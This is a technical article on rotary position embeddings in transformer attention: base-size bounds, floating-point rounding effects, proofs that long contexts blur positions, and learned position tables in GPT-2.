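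This is good evidence that training sets the starting angles, and so the preferred distances. It does not show whether heads can distinguish neighbouring tokens, because the test sampled only distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A prediction can match the scores at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and still be wrong about how the scores differ between 1,024 and 1,025.

Starting angles may also explain why RoPE struggles to maintain decay beyond the training length. Shen, Yin and colleagues, who report this problem in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, suggest that the cause is a high proportion of obtuse angles between query pairs and key pairs. When a query pair and a key pair start at an obtuse angle, they contribute negatively to the attention score, and changing the angle between them enough makes the contribution positive.

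### Unique positions with tiny margins

Barbero and colleagues' construction guarantees that the chosen distance has the highest score, but it doesn't set a minimum gap between that score and the next highest. The guarantee holds because the standard frequencies never rotate a pair of dimensions back to exactly an earlier angle, though a designer can choose frequencies that do. For attention to tell distances apart, the gap must also be large enough to change the weights.

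Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, make the distinction precise for a head that uses one pair. The head has a target distance k, and its score at distance D is C · cos(θ(D − k)), where C is the score at the target. Over a range of L tokens from the target, the margin is

δ = 1 − (largest value of cos(θn) for n = 1, …, L)

The target's score exceeds every competitor's in that range by at least Cδ. Jerad and colleagues require a gap so large that the computer rounds the competitors' weights to zero. Giving the target at least ten times the weight of each competitor takes only a gap of ln 10, or about 2.3, so a score scale C of 2.3/δ is enough.

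For the fastest pair, with θ = 1, the margin collapses whenever the range takes in a new near-repeat, a position where the pair almost completes a whole number of turns:

| Tokens from the target | Distance from a whole number of turns (radians) | Margin δ | Scale C for a tenfold preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.040 | 58 |
| 19 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 204 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.0088 | 262 |
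| 44 | 0.018 | 0.00016 | 14,700 |
| 333 | 0.0088 | 0.000039 | 59,000 |
| 710 | 0.00006 | 0.0000000018 | 1.3 billion |

A scale of 5 is enough to separate the target from the next token, but at that scale a key 6 tokens from the target gets 82% of the target's weight, and a key 44 tokens away gets 99.9%. The positions remain mathematically unique throughout the table, but by 710 tokens the difference is far too small to be of practical use to this head.

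### How slower pairs separate the near-repeats

Xiong and colleagues picture the encoding as a helix. The fastest pair of dimensions moves around a circle, and a slower pair supplies the height, so points that share a place on the circle lie on different coils. In their three-dimensional drawing, a larger base brings points on adjacent coils much closer together, though they expect the effect to be weaker with many dimensions.

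The second and third pairs separate the positions at which the first pair comes closest to repeating. At base 10,000, they turn 0.866 and 0.750 radians per token. After 44 tokens, the second pair is 0.40 radians past a whole number of turns and the third is about a quarter turn past. After 710 tokens, the second pair is 0.92 radians short of a whole number of turns, which is enough to separate the positions without the third.

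A head with equal amplitude on these three pairs needs a total scale of about 6.4 to give the target ten times the weight of the next token. At that scale, a key 44 tokens from the target is as easy to reject as the next token. But the three pairs together nearly repeat at 50 tokens, where each is within 0.7 radians of a whole number of turns, so a key at that distance gets 55% of the target's weight.

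Spreading the amplitude over all 64 pairs removes near-repeats over a wide range of distances. At any distance D, each pair with a wavelength between 4D/3 and 4D has made between a quarter and three quarters of a turn, so its cosine is zero or negative. Geometric spacing at base 10,000 puts at least 7 of the 64 pairs in this band for every distance from 5 to about 13,600 tokens, so K(D) cannot exceed 57/64, or about 0.89, in that range. K(D) also stays below 0.90 at distances of 2 to 4 tokens.

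The next token, with a similarity of 0.97, is thus the hardest position to separate from the target. Xiong and colleagues assumed this when they measured only consecutive images, but warned that it might not hold for a very large base. By the counting argument, it holds up to 13,600 tokens when the pairs are equally weighted and the base is 10,000.

This protection makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart, because most of the 64 pairs hardly turn in a single step. They add to the score without adding much to the gap between neighbours. With all 64 pairs, a tenfold preference over the next token requires a total scale of 2.3/0.0298, or about 77, compared with 5 for the fastest pair alone. At base 500,000, the required scale rises to 104.

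In a head with 128 dimensions, a scale of 77 requires a query and a key each about 30 units long. If their coordinates have a typical size of 1, the vectors are about 11 units long, and the target gets just 1.4 times the weight of its neighbour. Longer vectors also magnify the wobbles in the curve. For a head with its target at distance zero, a scale of 77 gives a key 44 tokens away nearly ten times the weight of an identical key 41 tokens away.

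A head that picks out one exact position does best with most of its amplitude on the fastest pairs and some on slower ones, and trained models seem to tend toward this pattern. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that attend to a fixed position mostly through the fastest pairs. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that concentrate on a fixed distance, which appears as a diagonal line in a plot of the attention weights. It split 64 rotary pairs into three groups by speed and left out one group at a time when computing the scores. Across three models, the diagonal weakened most without the fastest 21 pairs, mildly without the middle 21, and least without the slowest 22.

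## How large the rotary base must be, and where rounding sets a limit

The size of the base matters most for a head that matches content anywhere in the text. In such a head, a similar key must outscore an unrelated one even at a great distance, which requires a large base. But a large base also produces small rotations, which rounding can erase.

### The lower bound

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, by a team at the Chinese company Baichuan, derives a minimum base from the comparison described earlier, between a random key and a similar key that equals the query plus noise. Let the coordinates of the query and the random key have mean μ and variance σ². If x and y are the query's coordinates in one rotary pair, the similar key's expected score from that pair at distance D is

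E[x² + y²] cos(Dθ) = 2(μ² + σ²) cos(Dθ)

because the sine terms cancel. The random key's expected score is 2μ² cos(Dθ). Subtracting the second from the first and adding up the pairs gives

expected advantage of the similar key = 2σ² Σᵢ cos(Dθᵢ)

The sum is the similarity curve K(D) multiplied by the number of pairs. At distances where the sum is negative, the head on average gives an unrelated token a higher attention score than a similar one. The team therefore searched numerically for the smallest base that, with 64 pairs, keeps the sum at zero or above at every distance in the context window. Jianlin Su (2024) repeated the search on a finer grid in *Transformer Upgrade Roadmap*.

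| Context (tokens) | Minimum base, Baichuan | Minimum base, Su |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| 2K | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| 4K | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| 8K | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| 16K | 310,000 | 230,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 | 630,000 |
| 64K | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 128K | 7.8 million | 4.9 million |
| 256K | 36 million | 24 million |
| 512K | 64 million | 58 million |
| 1M | 510 million | 65 million |

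Some of Su's values are lower because a coarse search misses some solutions. The condition can hold at one base, fail at a slightly larger one and then hold again, so a base above the minimum can still fail it.

Su calculates that with infinitely many pairs, the base would only need to be about 1.6 times the context length, or 1.7 million for 1M tokens. The minimum is far higher for 64 pairs because the cosines of the fast pairs add up to an irregular total that is sometimes well below zero, and the slow pairs have to outweigh it even at its lowest. A base can therefore fail because of a handful of isolated distances.

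The table also assumes that every pair varies equally. The general form of the proof weights each cosine by the variance of its pair, so a head that matches content mainly through slow pairs can work with a smaller base.

### Low perplexity without retrieval

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* that fine-tuning with a base either smaller or larger than 10,000 helped models handle texts beyond their training length. With a small base, every pair completes its full range of angles during training, so longer texts contain no unfamiliar angles. The Baichuan team tested a small base by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 32K tokens with a base of 500. Perplexity stayed low even at 128K tokens, but the model failed to retrieve information from texts of only 1K tokens, a quarter of its original context length. The team's explanation is that the model now attended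 mostly to nearby tokens, which are enough to predict most words, and that adding more distant text does not make those predictions worse.

The team also fine-tuned the model with other bases and tested it on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks. The average scores were:

| Base | 4K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.8 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 77.9 | 14.2 |
| 200,000 | 86.5 | 61.1 |
| 600,000 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
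| 5 million | 86.4 | 67.7 |
| 1 billion | 80.1 | 65.8 |

The minimum base for 32K tokens is about 640,000, but scores don't change sharply at that point. Most of the gain comes from raising the base from 10,000 to 200,000. Raising it further makes a clearer difference when many keys resemble the target. In one such RULER task, accuracy at 32K tokens rose from 32% at base 200,000 to 47% at 600,000 and 66% at 5 million.

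Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, print a similar table for Llama 2 7B, but its 32K averages exactly match the Baichuan scores averaged without two of the 13 tasks, so it is not an independent replication. They also report separate results at 64K tokens, where the minimum base is 2.1 million. Models trained at that length scored 66.9 with a base of 1 million, about half the minimum, compared with 68.8 with 5 million and 69.4 with 10 million.

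The Baichuan team tested this more directly by comparing two sets of frequencies that both avoid unfamiliar angles at 32K tokens. With a base of 5 million, the sum of cosines was never negative. The other set, which slowed the slowest 20 pairs eightfold and adjusted the rest, made the sum negative at 97 distances up to 15K tokens and at 2,554 distances up to 30K. The model had to retrieve the number on one line among many similar lines. At 15K tokens the second set did better, with an accuracy of 0.40 against 0.33, but at 30K it scored 0.00 against 0.27. A few negative sums therefore seem harmless, but unfamiliar angles cannot explain the score of zero at 30K.

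Fine-tuning may also make small bases perform worse because the model must adapt to new frequencies. To rule this out, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100 and a context of 4,096 tokens. It could retrieve information only from about the latest 500 tokens. This supports the general claim but not the exact bound. With 64 pairs and a base of 100, the sum turns negative at about 60 tokens, and even a head that used only the slowest pair would lose its preference for similar tokens after a quarter turn, at about 146 tokens. The team notes that a stack of layers can carry information further than any single layer, which may explain the difference.

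### How current models compare

Meta's Llama 2 worked at its full context of 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000, just over a third of Su's minimum for that length. Llama 3 used a base of 500,000 for 8,192 tokens, about six times the minimum. Su considered this too high and guessed that Meta was leaving room for longer texts. Llama 3.1 extended the context to 128K tokens with the same base, which is a tenth of the minimum for that length. But it also slows the slow pairs further, which changes the sum, so the table does not apply to it directly.

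The bound disappears if a head leaves at least half of its dimensions unrotated. An unrotated pair contributes cos(0) = 1 at every distance, so, as Su points out, the sum cannot be negative at any base. GLM-5 has the equivalent of 96 unrotated pairs and 32 rotary pairs per head, so its sum is always at least 96 − 32 = 64. The argument assumes that the rotated and unrotated dimensions vary equally, but it helps explain how DeepSeek-V4 can support a million-token context with a base of 160,000 in its long-range branches.

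The bound concerns how well a head can recognise matching content at a distance. A head that meets it may still be unable to tell the matching token from its neighbour. For example, a head with no rotation would be ideal by this measure, although it could not use rotation to tell two positions apart.

Tasks that depend on position can favour different bases. Jerad and colleagues trained models to recognise strings that begin or end with a certain letter. Of the seven bases they tested, models generalised worst to longer strings with a base of 10,000, and both smaller and larger bases did better. With that base, models were on average perfect only up to a length of 147 when the task depended on the first letter, and 46 when it depended on the last.

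### Bounds from the slowest pair

Liu derives lower bounds on the base from the slowest pair alone. The simplest requires the context length to be less than 2π times the base, which is about one full turn of that pair. In the proof, Liu wrongly concludes that the entire encoding repeats whenever one pair completes a whole number of turns. The other pairs have not returned to their starting angles at that point.

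With a base of 10,000, the similarity curve for all 64 pairs is about −0.05 at the proposed limit of 62,832 tokens, while a true repeat would give 1. The curve Liu plots, which falls smoothly from 1 to −1 and returns almost to 1 at the limit, is that of a single pair. All 64 pairs together could reach −1 only if each were half a turn from its start at the same distance. The limit is approximate even for the slowest pair, because with 64 pairs its frequency is slightly higher than 1/base and it completes a turn after about 54,400 tokens.

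A stricter bound requires the slowest pair's cosine to stay above a chosen threshold ε throughout a context of L tokens:

base ≥ L / arccos(ε)

For ε = 0.95, the base must be at least 3.15 times the context length, which keeps the slowest pair within 18 degrees of its starting angle. This condition is reasonable for a pair that a head uses to match content, but Liu chooses the threshold rather than deriving it from what attention needs.

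For a model with N layers, Liu multiplies the cosines of all the layers together and requires the product to stay above ε:

cosᴺ(L/base) ≥ ε, so base ≥ L / arccos(ε^(1/N))

For small angles, this raises the minimum base roughly in proportion to √N. With N = 32 layers and ε = 0.95, the base must be at least 17.7 times the context length, or about 72,000 for Llama 2.

Transformers don't perform this multiplication. Standard attention passes on an average of unrotated values, and the next layer computes new queries and keys from it and rotates those, so no vector accumulates 32 rotations. Each cosine is an intended part of a score and does not shrink the head's output by that factor. Mistakes in one layer can affect later ones, but the size of that effect depends on the trained weights and can't be calculated from the base and number of layers.

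Liu supports the depth bound with reports that Llama 2 does badly when the relevant information is in the middle of a text. But if the signal weakened with distance, the model should do worst when the information is at the beginning, furthest from a question at the end. Liu's comparison also labels the original Llama, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 unstable at their normal context lengths, although all three work there. Liu calls them marginal but operational, which makes the bound hard to test.

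### Where rounding enters

Most large models do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but 257 needs a ninth digit and rounds to 256. From there, the gap between representable numbers doubles at each power of two, reaching 64 just above 8,192 and 1,024 just above 131,072. The effect on RoPE depends on which quantity the software rounds.

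Rounding the position is the most damaging error. Every rotary pair then receives the same wrong position, so dozens of tokens in a row can have identical position signals. This is a severe form of position aliasing, in which a key gets the same score at different positions. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024) describes this rounding error in a version of Google's Gemma for the Keras software library, where positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. Google DeepMind's version avoided the problem by storing positions as 32-bit whole numbers.

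The same mistake has since turned up in image and video generators. In several models in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, PyTorch's autocast feature, which automatically switches operations to a lower precision, had been converting position numbers to bfloat16. A code change recorded by SemanticDiff fixes this.

Software can also keep the position exact but round the angle, which is the product of position and frequency. At position 5,001, the fastest pair's angle of 5,001 radians rounds to 4,992. A pair that turns 0.001 radians per token has an angle of 5.001, which rounds to 5 and stays the same for about 31 tokens. The rounded angles jump at different positions for different pairs, so neighbouring tokens usually still differ in some pair. However, the fast pairs no longer turn by a steady amount per token.

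The float32 format has 24 significant binary digits, which largely solves both problems. Near position 1 million, rounding changes a fast pair's angle by at most about 0.03 radians, while the pair turns nearly 1 radian per token. Hugging Face's Transformers library has computed RoPE in float32 since version 4.38.2, according to Daniel and Michael Han. NVIDIA's documentation for *rope utils* describes storing the angles in float32. Another version of that page describes storing the sines and cosines in the model's own number format. If that format is bfloat16, each sine and cosine is slightly wrong, but the error does not grow with position.

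Rounding the rotated queries and keys is harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues explain that software typically rotates them in float32, then converts them to bfloat16 for FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for computing attention. Each coordinate can then be wrong by up to 1 part in 256. For a pair with amplitude 10, the combined errors can change the score by up to about 0.08. That is small compared with the fastest pair's neighbour gap of up to 9.6, but about eight times the 0.01 gap of a pair that turns 0.001 radians per token.

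As a rough rule, a pair that rotates less than about 0.008 radians per token cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring positions after this conversion. That applies to 40 of the 64 pairs in Llama 3.1, and to 30 at a base of 10,000. These slow pairs contributed little to the neighbour gap anyway, so the loss matters less than it may appear. Rounding can also erase the small differences between near-repeats. After 710 tokens, for example, the fastest pair is only 0.00006 radians from a whole number of turns.

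### The proposed upper limit

Liu argues that rounding limits the base to the inverse of the format's relative precision, or about 8.4 million in float32 and 128 in bfloat16. Above that limit, Liu says, adding the slowest pair's rotation to the position number leaves the number unchanged, so the encoding can no longer distinguish neighbouring tokens.

But software multiplies the position p by the frequency θ rather than adding them. The angles pθ and (p + 1)θ therefore differ by one part in p, however small θ is, so float32 can keep neighbouring angles distinct up to about position 8.4 million at any ordinary base. A limit related to Liu's does apply to individual pairs, because when a very slow pair turns by one step, the rounded query or key may not change. The faster pairs still change, and even the slow pair changes after enough tokens.

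Results from models with large bases also contradict a hard upper limit on the base. LongCat-Flash and Qwen3.6 both use a base of 10 million. In the Baichuan experiments, a base of 1 billion put 14 of the 64 pairs below the float32 threshold, but the RULER score at 32K tokens was only about two points below the best. A very large base may still be a poor choice, since the same model lost about seven points at 4K. The Baichuan team leaves open whether the base has an upper bound.

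### Measured effects of rounding

Wang and colleagues measured the remaining error by adding the same number to every position in a text. In exact arithmetic, this would leave the attention weights unchanged because the distances between tokens stay the same. They compared shifts of up to 2,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens each. The attention weights changed in bfloat16, but the effect disappeared in float32. The bfloat16 effect was smaller in a model with random weights, so training had made the model more sensitive to rounding.

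Most of the change came from attention to the first token. Without that token, a shift barely changed the weights of the others. The change in the first token's scores also grew as text length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens. These results show that rounding makes RoPE depend slightly on absolute position, but they do not measure whether the model confuses neighbouring tokens.

To see whether the rounding error affects performance, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on long sequences of several documents, with no attention between documents. They compared numbering positions continuously through the sequence with restarting the numbering at each document, which would be equivalent in exact arithmetic. Restarting gave better RULER scores in 14 of 17 comparisons, but the largest gain was only 2.5 points and most were below 1.3. Scores also fluctuated during training, and they averaged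 the last five checkpoints rather than repeating the runs. They present the link to rounding as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

AnchorAttention, a proposed remedy for the rounding problem, gives all the documents in a sequence a shared first token at a fixed position. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the RULER score at 128K tokens from 34.0 with full attention to 51.5. Much of this gain may have nothing to do with rounding, because AnchorAttention also stops tokens from attending to unrelated documents, which full attention allows.

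## Proofs that long contexts blur positions

A base above the minimum keeps a similar key ahead of an unrelated one on average, but many individual attention scores can still break that order. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) study such failures in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. They prove that as the context grows, RoPE scores stop reliably favoring nearby tokens and stop ranking different tokens consistently. In both cases the probability of failure approaches one half. Two of the eight authors, Yufeng Du and Hao Peng, later wrote *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* with Yuyang Wu, which drops some of the assumptions and reaches more hopeful conclusions about what designers can do.

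Du and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Keys compared | Distances compared | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position inversion | one key | near and far | the far position scores higher |
| Position aliasing | one key | any two | both positions score the same |
| Semantic reversal | two keys | the same for both | the ranking at distance zero flips |
| Token aliasing | two keys | the same for both | both keys score the same |

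Du and colleagues call semantic reversal "token inversion". In both kinds of aliasing, "the same" means equal after the computer has rounded the scores.

### From cosines to coin tosses

In this argument, the query and key are fixed, and the distance D between them is random within a window of L tokens. The score is a sum of waves, Σᵢ aᵢ cos(Dθᵢ + φᵢ), in which the fast and slow pairs of dimensions behave very differently.

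The slow pairs determine the average score over a long window. A fast pair passes through all its angles many times within the window, so its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues show that over a window of L tokens, the average contribution of a pair with frequency θ is at most π/(Lθ) times its amplitude. For the fastest pair and 32,768 tokens, that is about 0.0001 of the amplitude. The slowest pair in Llama 3.1 barely rotates over the same window, so if it starts aligned, its average contribution is 99.9% of its amplitude.

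The fast pairs determine the spread of the score. The square of a cosine averages one half, so a fast pair with amplitude a adds a²/2 to the score's variance. The product of two different fast pairs averages almost zero, so their variances add. For example, 42 fast pairs with amplitude 1 have a combined variance of 21 and a standard deviation of about 4.6.

Du and colleagues also rely on a central limit theorem that Salem and Zygmund published in 1947. It concerns sums of waves in which each frequency is larger than the next by at least a fixed factor, which is about 1.23 in Llama 3.1. Such sums approximately follow a normal distribution, even though only the distance is random. Wu and colleagues found that scores from trained models closely match this prediction.

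As the window grows, more dimension pairs complete many turns and contribute to the spread of the scores instead of their average. Once even the slowest pair has completed many turns, the average score is close to zero and depends very little on where the window begins. The same key then has the same distribution of scores in a near stretch of text as in a far one, so position inversion, where the far key scores higher, happens about half the time.

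Semantic reversal depends on the lead, which is the preferred key's score minus the other key's score at the same distance. Both scores are sums of waves with the same frequencies, so their difference is too, and the same reasoning applies. The lead starts out positive, but over a long enough window it is negative about half the time.

### What the proofs assume

According to Wu and colleagues, the earlier proofs keep the query and key vectors fixed and vary only their positions. The normal approximation requires that no single pair's amplitude dominates. The estimates of how failure grows with context length also assume that amplitudes vary regularly from pair to pair. The theoretical estimate for semantic reversal compares a key with an imaginary key that has the same amplitudes but is perfectly aligned with the query in every pair.

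Trained heads can violate the first assumption, since some previous-token heads depend mostly on a few fast pairs. When a single pair dominates, the distribution isn't a bell curve, because a cosine is near its two extremes more often than near zero.

The limit itself is also a problem, because a score with 64 pairs can never exceed the sum of its amplitudes, whereas values drawn from a bell curve have no upper bound. Wu and colleagues point out that lengthening the window alone cannot remove this mismatch. Their own versions of the two limit theorems require it to vanish, so the theorems' premise is never true for a fixed head.

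For at least some bases, the limit is still one half even if the lead doesn't follow a bell curve. With a base of 500,000 and 64 pairs, whole-number multiples of the frequencies and 2π never add up to zero unless every multiplier is zero. A theorem by Hermann Weyl then implies that over a long enough window, the pairs pass through all combinations of angles equally often. Moving every pair half a turn reverses the lead's sign without changing its size, so the lead is negative half the time, whatever the amplitudes. At a base of 10,000, the frequencies include 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another, so the limit can differ from one half for some leads.

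The limit describes a context far longer than the 131,072 tokens Meta advertises for Llama 3.1. The model's slowest-rotating pair of dimensions needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn (before any rescaling), so it completes only a twentieth of a turn over the full context.

### The trade-off in numbers

Du and colleagues conclude that a larger base helps a model tell tokens apart but "inevitably sacrifices" its ability to tell positions apart. With a larger base, more pairs of dimensions rotate very little across the window. These pairs help keep the preferred key's attention score above the others, but their contribution to the score changes little from one position to another.

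It is worth checking how large each effect is. Take a lead with amplitude 1 in each of 64 pairs, all aligned at distance zero. It starts at 64 and then follows 64 · K(D), which is the same sum of cosines that *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* requires to stay at or above zero. The smooth part of this sum falls with distance, and the fast pairs make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 3 to 5. Treating the fluctuations as normally distributed gives these estimates for distances around each value:

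| Distance (tokens) | Average lead, base 10,000 | Reversed | Average lead, base 500,000 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | under 1% | 27.0 | under 1% |
| 4,000 | 2.2 | 30% | 20.2 | under 1% |
| 16,000 | −3.2 | 75% | 13.5 | under 1% |
| 64,000 | −0.4 | 53% | 6.7 | 7% |
| 128,000 | −0.5 | 53% | 3.4 | 23% |

With a base of 10,000, the reversal rate rises above one half and then settles near it. With a base of 500,000, the rate is still well below one half at 128,000 tokens. The larger base helps attention tell tokens apart.

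Suppose the same sum is the score of a single key in a head that favours nearby tokens. Moving the key from around 1,000 tokens away to around 2,000 lowers its average score by 4.8 at base 10,000 and by 3.4 at base 500,000. Because scores fluctuate around these averages, the farther position scores higher about 19% of the time at the smaller base and 23% at the larger one. This loss from using the larger base is small compared with the gain. The separation between adjacent positions also falls by only about a quarter, as the similarity curve showed.

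Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the larger base is better for position too. The farther key scores higher than the nearer one about 30% of the time, compared with 50% at base 10,000, where the average score has already stopped falling with distance. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong for this measure and this head. Raising the base would not harm a head that relies only on the fastest pair, at any distance, because the base does not affect that pair.

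### Why equal scores become common

Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay exactly the same when a key moves to another position or a different key takes its place. Rounding helps explain why. In bfloat16, a score with a magnitude between 0.5 and 16 can take only 1,280 values, counting both signs. A window of 131,072 tokens has about 100 distances for each of those values, so many distances must share a score. Doubling the window doubles the number of distances per value.

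The number of ties depends heavily on the number format. Float32 has 65,536 times as many values in the same range, so a typical distance would not tie exactly with any other in this window. But near-ties are still common, and attention can hardly tell the distances in them apart.

Whether a tie matters depends on which distances share the score. A tie between distances of 12 and 90,000 tokens does not affect a head choosing between two adjacent tokens, unless a matching key is also 90,000 tokens away.

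### Unequal weights across pairs

Wu and colleagues allow any amplitudes, so their definitions apply directly to queries and keys from trained models. They measure the size of a score by

U = √(Σᵢ aᵢ²)

and define the normalised neighbour gap at distance D as

g(D) = |S(D + 1) − S(D)| / U

where S is the score. Dividing by U means that a head can't get a larger gap merely by having longer vectors. This makes heads comparable, but it also hides the real advantage of longer vectors. The reversal probability is the fraction of distances in the window at which the lead is negative.

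The third quantity is the share of the score that belongs to fast pairs:

r = √(Σ aᵢ² over fast pairs) / U

The fast pairs hold a fraction r² of the energy, so r = 0.7 means they hold 49%. Wu and colleagues count a pair as fast only if it turns far enough for them to guarantee its average and variance within a chosen tolerance. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, which has 64 pairs and a base of 1 million, a pair must turn at least 6,472 radians within the window, or about 1,030 full turns. Only 8 pairs qualify in a window of 32,768 tokens, and 14 in a window of 131,072.

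A small example shows that changing r reduces one failure and worsens the other. Suppose a lead in Qwen3-8B has U = 1, with the fast share spread equally over the eight fastest pairs and the rest on the slowest pair, which starts aligned. Together, the fast pairs then have a standard deviation of r/√2, and the slow pair contributes √(1 − r²) until it begins to turn. The typical neighbour gap below is the root mean square over the window.

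| Fast share r | Typical neighbour gap | Reversed, 32,768 tokens | Reversed, 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 7% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 25% | 31% |

A larger fast share and a longer window both make reversals more common, but only the larger fast share widens the neighbour gap. If a task needs a typical gap of 0.28 and can tolerate reversals at 10% of distances, r must be at least 0.7, and at that value the reversal rate reaches 10% at a window of about 640,000 tokens. Beyond that length, no choice of r satisfies both requirements in this arrangement. After about 5 million tokens, the slowest pair has completed a full turn, and the reversal rate is one half for every r.

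### The general theorem and its size

Wu and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't depend on how the amplitudes are arranged. The proof has three steps:

1. If the largest neighbour gap in the window is to reach a required level, the fast share r must exceed a certain minimum, because slow pairs turn too little to produce the gap. The minimum rises with the window length.
2. A large enough fast share limits the average lead and guarantees a certain spread around it.
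3. If the lead is roughly normally distributed, a small average and a large spread imply a minimum reversal probability. This minimum also never falls as the window grows.

Once the minimum exceeds the tolerated rate, the lead cannot meet both requirements. Wu and colleagues call the last window length before this happens M_max. The theorem covers a finite list of window lengths and requires the true reversal rate at each to be within a stated error of the normal approximation. It excludes only windows longer than M_max, so shorter ones may still fail.

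For Qwen3-8B's frequencies, the general bound is very loose. With the tolerance used in the experiments, the minimum reversal probability stays at zero until all 64 pairs count as fast, which takes about 5.2 billion tokens. This holds for any required gap up to 1.3, and a head that puts everything on the fastest pair reaches a gap of only 0.96. Even the most lenient tolerance the theorem allows requires more than 100 million tokens. The bound is loose partly because the proof has to cover leads in which many slow pairs add up. Wu and colleagues call it deliberately conservative, and they use the exact average and variance instead when measuring real heads.

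The theorem proves that a limit exists, but it gives no specific result for windows of 128K or 1M tokens. The true limit for a given head depends on that head's amplitudes and starting angles, and is probably much lower, as the small case suggests.

The theorem also applies both requirements to the same lead, which is the difference between two keys' scores. Its neighbour gap is the change in that difference between neighbouring positions, not the change in one key's score. Two keys with identical fast parts and different slow parts avoid the conflict. Their fast parts cancel in the lead, so it stays stable for as long as the slow pairs do, while each key's own score still varies from one position to the next.

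The fast-rotating parts cancel only if both keys are at the same distance from the query. Two tokens in a real text never are, so these parts don't cancel when their attention scores are compared. The definition of semantic reversal leaves out this second source of error, which could increase the total error, but it also counts reversals at distances where the two tokens might never occur.

### From one comparison to a whole model

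A head can lose its preference for nearby tokens and still track position. For example, a head built to attend exactly 1,000 tokens back should weight that distance more heavily than 500, but the near–far test would count this as a failure. Wu and colleagues state that a failure rate of one half does not mean that all positional information has disappeared. The fluctuations that look like noise when the distance is random are a fixed function of distance, and they distinguish one position from the next.

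Averaging over the window can also be misleading because it weights every distance equally, and most distances in a window of 128,000 tokens are very long. A previous-token head only needs its score at a distance of one to be higher than its scores at other distances, so it doesn't matter how the scores at 60,000 and 90,000 tokens compare.

Models that leave part of each head unrotated can avoid one of the two limits. The unrotated dimensions add a constant to the lead, and if that constant favours the right key, the reversal rate need not approach one half. But the constant cancels when a head compares two positions of the same key, so it does not affect position inversion.

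The most important objection is that a model has many heads. One head can keep most of its amplitude on slow pairs to match content, while another uses fast pairs to locate tokens. Both theorems cover only a single comparison in a single head, so they don't rule this out. Heads can also compensate for one another's errors. If nine heads each independently reverse a preference at 30% of distances, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. A majority vote would not help if each head's reversal rate were 50%.

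Aliasing should shrink even faster. With 1,280 possible scores, a position shares its score with about 100 others in one head. If a second head's scores are unrelated to the first's, an average of about 0.08 positions will tie with it in both heads. Real heads are not independent, and later layers receive weighted averages of values rather than the scores themselves, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well several heads could tell positions apart.

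Du and colleagues reply that, in their empirical analysis, multiple heads and layers are not enough to overcome the limitations. This claim is weaker than the theorems, because experiments can show that particular trained models fail but not that every arrangement of heads would. A failure of the whole model can also have other causes, such as competition from thousands of irrelevant tokens in the softmax or too few training examples that require exact positions. The reply therefore supports the view that current models have not solved the problem, but leaves open whether RoPE prevents them from solving it.

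Wu and colleagues instead recommend designs that give heads complementary roles. They state that their analysis leaves out changes in the query and key vectors, the softmax and all later layers.

Their measurements illustrate how hard it is to infer a model's behaviour from single attention heads. They computed average neighbour gaps and reversal rates from the queries and keys of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings, then ranked the settings by which weakness was relatively greater. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. Reasoning tasks mostly ranked as more prone to semantic reversal, and retrieval among many similar keys ranked as more prone to small neighbour gaps.

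The exception was the task that depends most directly on adjacent positions, finding the element next to a given one. Its three settings ranked between 34th and 38th for relative susceptibility to semantic reversal in Llama, but were the top three in Qwen. Only the Llama ranking fits the expectation that small neighbour gaps would be the main weakness in this task.

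## What learned position tables look like

Training sets each row of a learned position table separately, so the finished tables show what spacing emerges when no designer imposes it. The evidence comes from older models: BERT and RoBERTa (2019), which fill in blanks and attend in both directions, and GPT-2, OPT (2022) and Galactica (2022), which generate text with a causal mask.

### The helix in GPT-2

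In the smallest GPT-2, each row of the table has 768 numbers. Three directions account for about 90% of the variation between rows, and when the rows are plotted along those directions, they form a helix with neighbouring positions next to each other on the curve. The helix is clear in all five GPT-2 models that Stanford trained on other text and in all of OpenAI's four except the largest.

An ideal helix with radius r, a turn of ω radians per token and a rise of c per token has rows

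pₘ = (r cos ωm, r sin ωm, cm)

The distance between two rows that are k positions apart is then

‖pₘ₊ₖ − pₘ‖ = √(4r² sin²(ωk/2) + c²k²)

This depends on k but not on m, so the spacing is the same everywhere in the text. Without the rise, the rows would repeat after every full turn.

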